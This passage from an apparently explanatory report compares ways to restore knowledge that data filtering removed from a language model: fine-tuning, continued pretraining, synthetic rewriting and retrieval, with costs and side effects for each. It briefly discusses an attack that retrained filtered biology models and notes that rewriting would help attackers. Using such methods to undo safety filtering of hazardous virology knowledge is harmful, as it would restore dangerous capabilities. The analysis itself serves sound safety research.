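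The damage appeared in the test questions, which covered other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. The more unknown facts it learned, the more of these questions it got wrong. A simple formula explains 86 percent of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · *K*/*D* − 8.3 · *U*/*D*.

*D* is the number of training examples, and *K* and *U* are how many known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown and the model learns all of them, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by about 4 points. On a dataset with that mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0 percent to 38.8 percent after 50 passes.

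A dataset for restoring over-removed knowledge would consist mostly of facts the model doesn't know. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unknown facts alone, its accuracy fell from a peak of 37.5 percent to 25.8 percent at the end of training. On the facts the model had known best, accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. The team counts these errors as hallucinations, meaning invented answers, but didn't test whether the model had forgotten the facts or still stored them and answered wrongly.

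The harm also spread, to a lesser degree, to kinds of questions that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at saying who founded a company. The researchers think the model learns to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

They prevented the damage by replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", but this didn't restore any missing knowledge. The model declined about two fifths of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of the others right, however long the training lasted. Stopping training early also avoided most of the harm, but only because the model hadn't yet learned the new facts.

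The experiment covered one model and one kind of question, without the varied conversations that developers use in post-training. Earlier studies summarized in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) disagree about how much a model learns from question-and-answer pairs. Some found large gains, while one that used recent news found little. The tests may explain part of the disagreement. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that training on such pairs can teach a model the answer format or a shortcut, which raises its score without adding knowledge.

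Fine-tuning works better on facts that are already half known to a model. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used the same four categories and trained only on facts that were maybe known. Of about 72,000 facts unknown to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 3.4 percent moved to a higher category, although none of them were in the training data. But about 21 percent of the best-known facts moved to a lower one. Some of these changes are noise from the random prompts. A second round of training added the newly half-known facts and repeated some of the well-known ones, which increased the knowledge gained in that round by 24 percent. This method could help after a filter has removed part of the material on a subject, but it would help much less if the filter had removed nearly all of it, because few facts would be half known.

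### Why new facts displace old ones

To see how a model stores facts, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. The standard setup had 64,000 people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a home city. The researchers could word each fact in many ways, and tested the model with wordings it hadn't seen for that person. The model had 44 million parameters.

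Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned which answers are common, such as which cities are frequent birthplaces. Its loss then plateaued for a long time, and the plateau lasted longer when the data contained more people. The model began to learn facts about individuals only after the plateau.

The plateau is the time the model needs to build a lookup mechanism. To predict a birthplace, the model uses attention heads to carry information from the person's name to the point in the text just before the birthplace. When the researchers copied attention patterns from a model trained past the plateau into a new model, the new model began learning facts almost immediately.

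The models began inventing answers about unfamiliar people at the same time as they became able to recall facts about people in the training data. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. A model with no information about a person should give each city a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.61. Once the models could recall facts, they did worse than this on people absent from the training data, because they confidently predicted wrong cities. For instance, giving the right city a probability of 0.001 results in a loss of 6.91. A plausible reason for the invented answers is that the lookup mechanism returns an answer for any name, even if the model has stored nothing under it. The models were still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those in the training data, so a developer could detect some of the invented answers.

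It is hard to teach a trained model about new people. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new biographies, within a few hundred steps it forgot much of what it knew about the people in its original training data and learned almost nothing about the new ones. It forgot more when there were more new people. With longer training, it did learn the new biographies.

The attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, so the lookup mechanism was probably intact. The paper attributes the damage to the layers that store the facts, where new associations corrupt old ones. The same behavior appeared in a tiny network with only a storage layer and no attention.

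A common remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing old training data into the new. Replay helped the model recover old knowledge and reduced how much it had lost by the end, but did not prevent the initial drop.

The model reacted differently when it had already seen the people during pretraining. In another experiment, the researchers pretrained it on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. It knew the 8,000 well and got about 50 percent of the facts about the others right. Fine-tuning on the others raised that figure to nearly 70 percent without the sudden collapse. Like the results on half-known facts, this suggests that a developer can repair a model's knowledge of a subject more easily when pretraining covered it thinly than when it left the subject out entirely.

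The model was tiny and its facts were random, so knowing one person's birthplace didn't help it learn another's. Facts in virology are connected, so a model that already understands cells and proteins may learn them with less disturbance.

### Continued pretraining on a whole field

Continued pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists published examples of developers training an existing model further on one field. Two medical runs used 14.9 and 46.7 billion tokens. Runs for law used 30 to 520 billion, runs for mathematics 50 to 500 billion, and runs for programming 520 to 620 billion. Most of these runs used models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, though the largest legal run used up to 141 billion.

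The word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed an estimated 42 billion tokens, about the size of the larger medical run. A developer who kept the removed documents and later trained the model on them would therefore need a run similar in size to ones other teams have done. But the medical developers started with models already trained on a lot of medical text from the web, so they were adding to the models' knowledge of a subject rather than introducing a new one.

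The same procedure failed when Yang and colleagues tried it on a small collection of text. They continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and it then answered questions about the texts worse than before. The researchers suspect that heavy training on so little text damaged the model's general command of English, and that one version of each fact wasn't enough to learn from. A model may need to be trained on a fact hundreds or thousands of times, in different forms, to learn it.

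### Rewriting a small collection many times

The remedy is to have a language model write those different forms. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to list the people, places and ideas in each text, then to describe how the text relates them in pairs and groups of three. For example, given a linear algebra textbook, GPT-4 would write one passage about vectors and linear spaces and another about vectors and matrices. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, or 350 for each original token.

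After two passes through this text, mixed with ordinary web pages, the model's accuracy on four-choice questions answered without access to the originals rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Repeated paraphrasing helped much less, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens because the gains were growing too slowly. At the price the Geodesic team paid for its synthetic documents, about $500 per billion tokens, generating all 455 million tokens would cost around $230.

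Their mathematical model explains why rewriting helps although it adds no new information. A text may say that A is related to B, and elsewhere that B is related to C, without ever connecting A and C. A rewrite about A and C states the missing link, so the model doesn't have to work it out. After *t* rounds of rewriting, the share of links the model knows is roughly

*p* + *C* · (1 − Σₖ *μ*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)ᵗ),

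where *p* is the share that the sources state directly and *C* depends on how many more links follow from them. Each *μ*ₖ is the share of those further links that rewriting fills in at rate *a*ₖ. If every link had the same rate of 0.01, the first 100 rounds would bring 63 percent of the possible gain and the next 100 only 23 percent.

The formula also sets a ceiling of *p* + *C*. Rewriting can't produce facts that don't follow from the sources, so a developer who kept one virology textbook could restore only the removed knowledge that the book states or implies.

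Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, got larger gains by letting the model choose how to study each document. Their method has the model suggest study strategies that suit a document, such as a timeline for a historical period, and then apply each one. The model being trained generated its own study material, which worked slightly better than material from a model almost nine times its size.

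For each method, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 4 billion generated words. They tested it on obscure trivia whose answers are on Wikipedia and on questions about public companies' financial reports. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training on the source documents | Trivia | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
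| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Study strategies | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Study strategies suited to the test | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| None, but the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

Repeating the original documents, the weakest method, is also the most similar to the 305-million-token attack on the filtered biology models. The attack's results may therefore underestimate how much knowledge the same papers could restore. Rewriting would help an attacker too, because a model learns more from a small collection of good text when it is rewritten.

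Lin and colleagues point out that every major model has seen the Wikipedia facts several times in pretraining, so training on them may have strengthened weak knowledge instead of adding missing knowledge. The articles that Yang and colleagues used are a better test, because GPT-4 got only 51 percent of the questions right without them and 86 percent with them, so it hadn't learned most of the contents.

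A simpler method appears to work as well. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote seven fixed prompts that ask a model to rewrite a text, for example as an explanation of its key concepts, a case study or a discussion between two readers. They applied the prompts repeatedly to 200 short Wikipedia passages and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results. Accuracy on questions about the passages was 58.2 percent with five rewrites per passage and 70.7 percent with 27. They generated up to 3,200 rewrites per passage, or about 4,000 tokens for each original token.

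Tang and colleagues report that their method matches or beats both of the more elaborate methods when the total amount of text is equal. Methods that train the generator with reinforcement learning did well with little text but fell behind with more, because the generated texts became too similar.

### What large-scale rewriting damages

When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia pages to the rewritten trivia documents, the model's accuracy on the trivia questions dropped sharply. They restored it by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in as much ordinary pretraining text as rewritten Wikipedia text. The higher learning rate damaged the model's earlier abilities. The ordinary text restored them and, more surprisingly, also brought back the new facts, which the researchers can't yet explain. The run that recovered fully used 839 billion tokens, of which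 2.5 percent came from the trivia documents.

They then used the method to generate a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles, or roughly 170,000 per article. They trained the model on four passes through this text and an equal amount of ordinary text, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. Its score on SimpleQA, the full set of obscure questions from which the trivia test came, rose from 7.3 to 23.5 percent, compared with 17.1 percent for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

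The gains on two easier quizzes were much smaller (29.0 to 31.2 percent and 64.3 to 68.5 percent). Accuracy fell from 54.4 to 48.6 percent on school math and from 48.0 to 39.4 percent on short programming tasks, although half of the training text was ordinary pretraining data. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed (66.4 to 65.5 percent). A developer could probably recover some of the lost skills by adding math and code to the training text, but the team didn't test this.

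Rewriting all 42 billion tokens removed in *Deep Ignorance* at a ratio of 350 would take 14.7 trillion tokens. That is about as many as the pretraining of a leading open model, which Yang and colleagues put at 15 trillion, less than twice what the Wikipedia run used. Rewriting therefore makes more sense for facts that appear on only a few pages, while a developer with billions of removed tokens can train on the originals.

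### Supplying the text when the model needs it

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and connect it to a library of documents, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for biology papers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Businesses commonly do this when a model must answer questions about documents it wasn't trained on, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

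In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues compared retrieval with training. According to Yang and colleagues, continued pretraining on paraphrased Wikipedia articles did not consistently improve the models in that study. Training has since partly caught up with retrieval. In Yang and colleagues' own experiment, the search system split the 265 texts into passages and put the eight most relevant into the prompt.

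| Method | Accuracy on questions about the texts |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 model | 39.5% |
| Training on rewrites | 56.2% |
| Retrieval | 60.4% |
| Both | 62.6% |

Training on rewrites gave 80 percent of the gain from retrieval, and combining the two was slightly better than retrieval alone. The search found the right text for 99.6 percent of questions, a rate that would be harder to match in a library of millions of papers. Most of the remaining errors must come from how the model reads and reasons, since GPT-4 scored 86 percent with the right text in its prompt.

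Lin and colleagues' results depend on the type of question. For trivia, training on study material worked as well as putting the right document in the prompt. For finance, putting the document in the prompt scored 44 percent, while training reached at most 27 percent, because many of those questions require calculation or reasoning with the figures. The team didn't run its own search system, but it cites reports that modern ones perform almost as well as supplying the right document.

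Repairing over-removal with retrieval doesn't risk the model's other abilities, and developers can add or correct a document at any time. Knowledge in a model's parameters is expensive to update and, according to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), hard to trace back to its source. But the search takes time, and the extra text makes each prompt longer and more expensive. If the search finds the wrong passage, the model will usually repeat that passage's mistakes. And if the developer publishes the model's parameters, users without the document library don't get any of the missing knowledge.

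### What a library can't replace

A library helps only if the user or the model thinks to search for the right thing. Suppose a doctor describes a patient with fever, aching muscles and shortness of breath who recently cleaned out an old shed. A model that has learned virology may think of hantavirus, which people can catch from rodent droppings. A model without that knowledge might search for the doctor's words, find pages about influenza, and have no reason to look further.

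Yang and colleagues give examples of knowledge appearing without such a prompt. They trained their model on the rewrites and then on ordinary instructions. When asked a general question about how American dentistry has changed, it described a shift toward cosmetic work, which came from one of the articles, although the question didn't mention that article. It also compared the author's views on dentistry with his views on the film *Fight Club*, although no rewrite had covered both. These are single examples, and the team didn't measure how often the model does this.

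Retrieval also works less well for questions that need many facts at once. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives three reasons: splitting documents into passages breaks up the evidence, the top search results may not include everything relevant, and the retrieved passages must share limited space in the prompt. A model that can run several searches in a row has less trouble, but it still needs enough background knowledge to tell what is missing.

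In the finance results, the model reasoned better when given the right document than from memory, which is a reason not to overstate the advantage of stored knowledge. Lin and colleagues expect stored knowledge to help later models with indirect questions, but they did not measure this.

### The repair routes compared

None of these studies started from a model pretrained on filtered data. Apart from the small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained on invented biographies, the models were pretrained on ordinary web text, so they already had the vocabulary and background of most fields. A filtered model may learn the same text more slowly, or it may need basic material before it can learn from specialist papers. The costs below come from models of different sizes and are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

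| Route | What it can restore | Cost and side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post-training | Better use of facts the model half knows, but few new ones | Thousands of examples. Training until the model has learned many new facts makes it wrong about old ones. |
| Continued pretraining on the removed documents | Probably much of a field, if the developer kept the documents | Tens of billions of tokens, or an estimated $3,000 at most for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Old text must stay in the mixture to limit forgetting. |
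| Synthetic rewrites | The facts in a small collection and whatever follows from them | 350 to 4,000 generated tokens per original token, at about $500 per billion. The largest run lost about 6 points on school math and 9 on programming. |
| Retrieval | Facts that a search can find, while the library is connected | No training, but longer prompts and a search system to maintain. It doesn't supply the background needed to know what to look for. |
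| Retraining with a better filter | Everything the new filter keeps | The full cost of pretraining again: about $35,000 for a research model with 6.9 billion parameters, and around 15 trillion tokens for a leading open model. |
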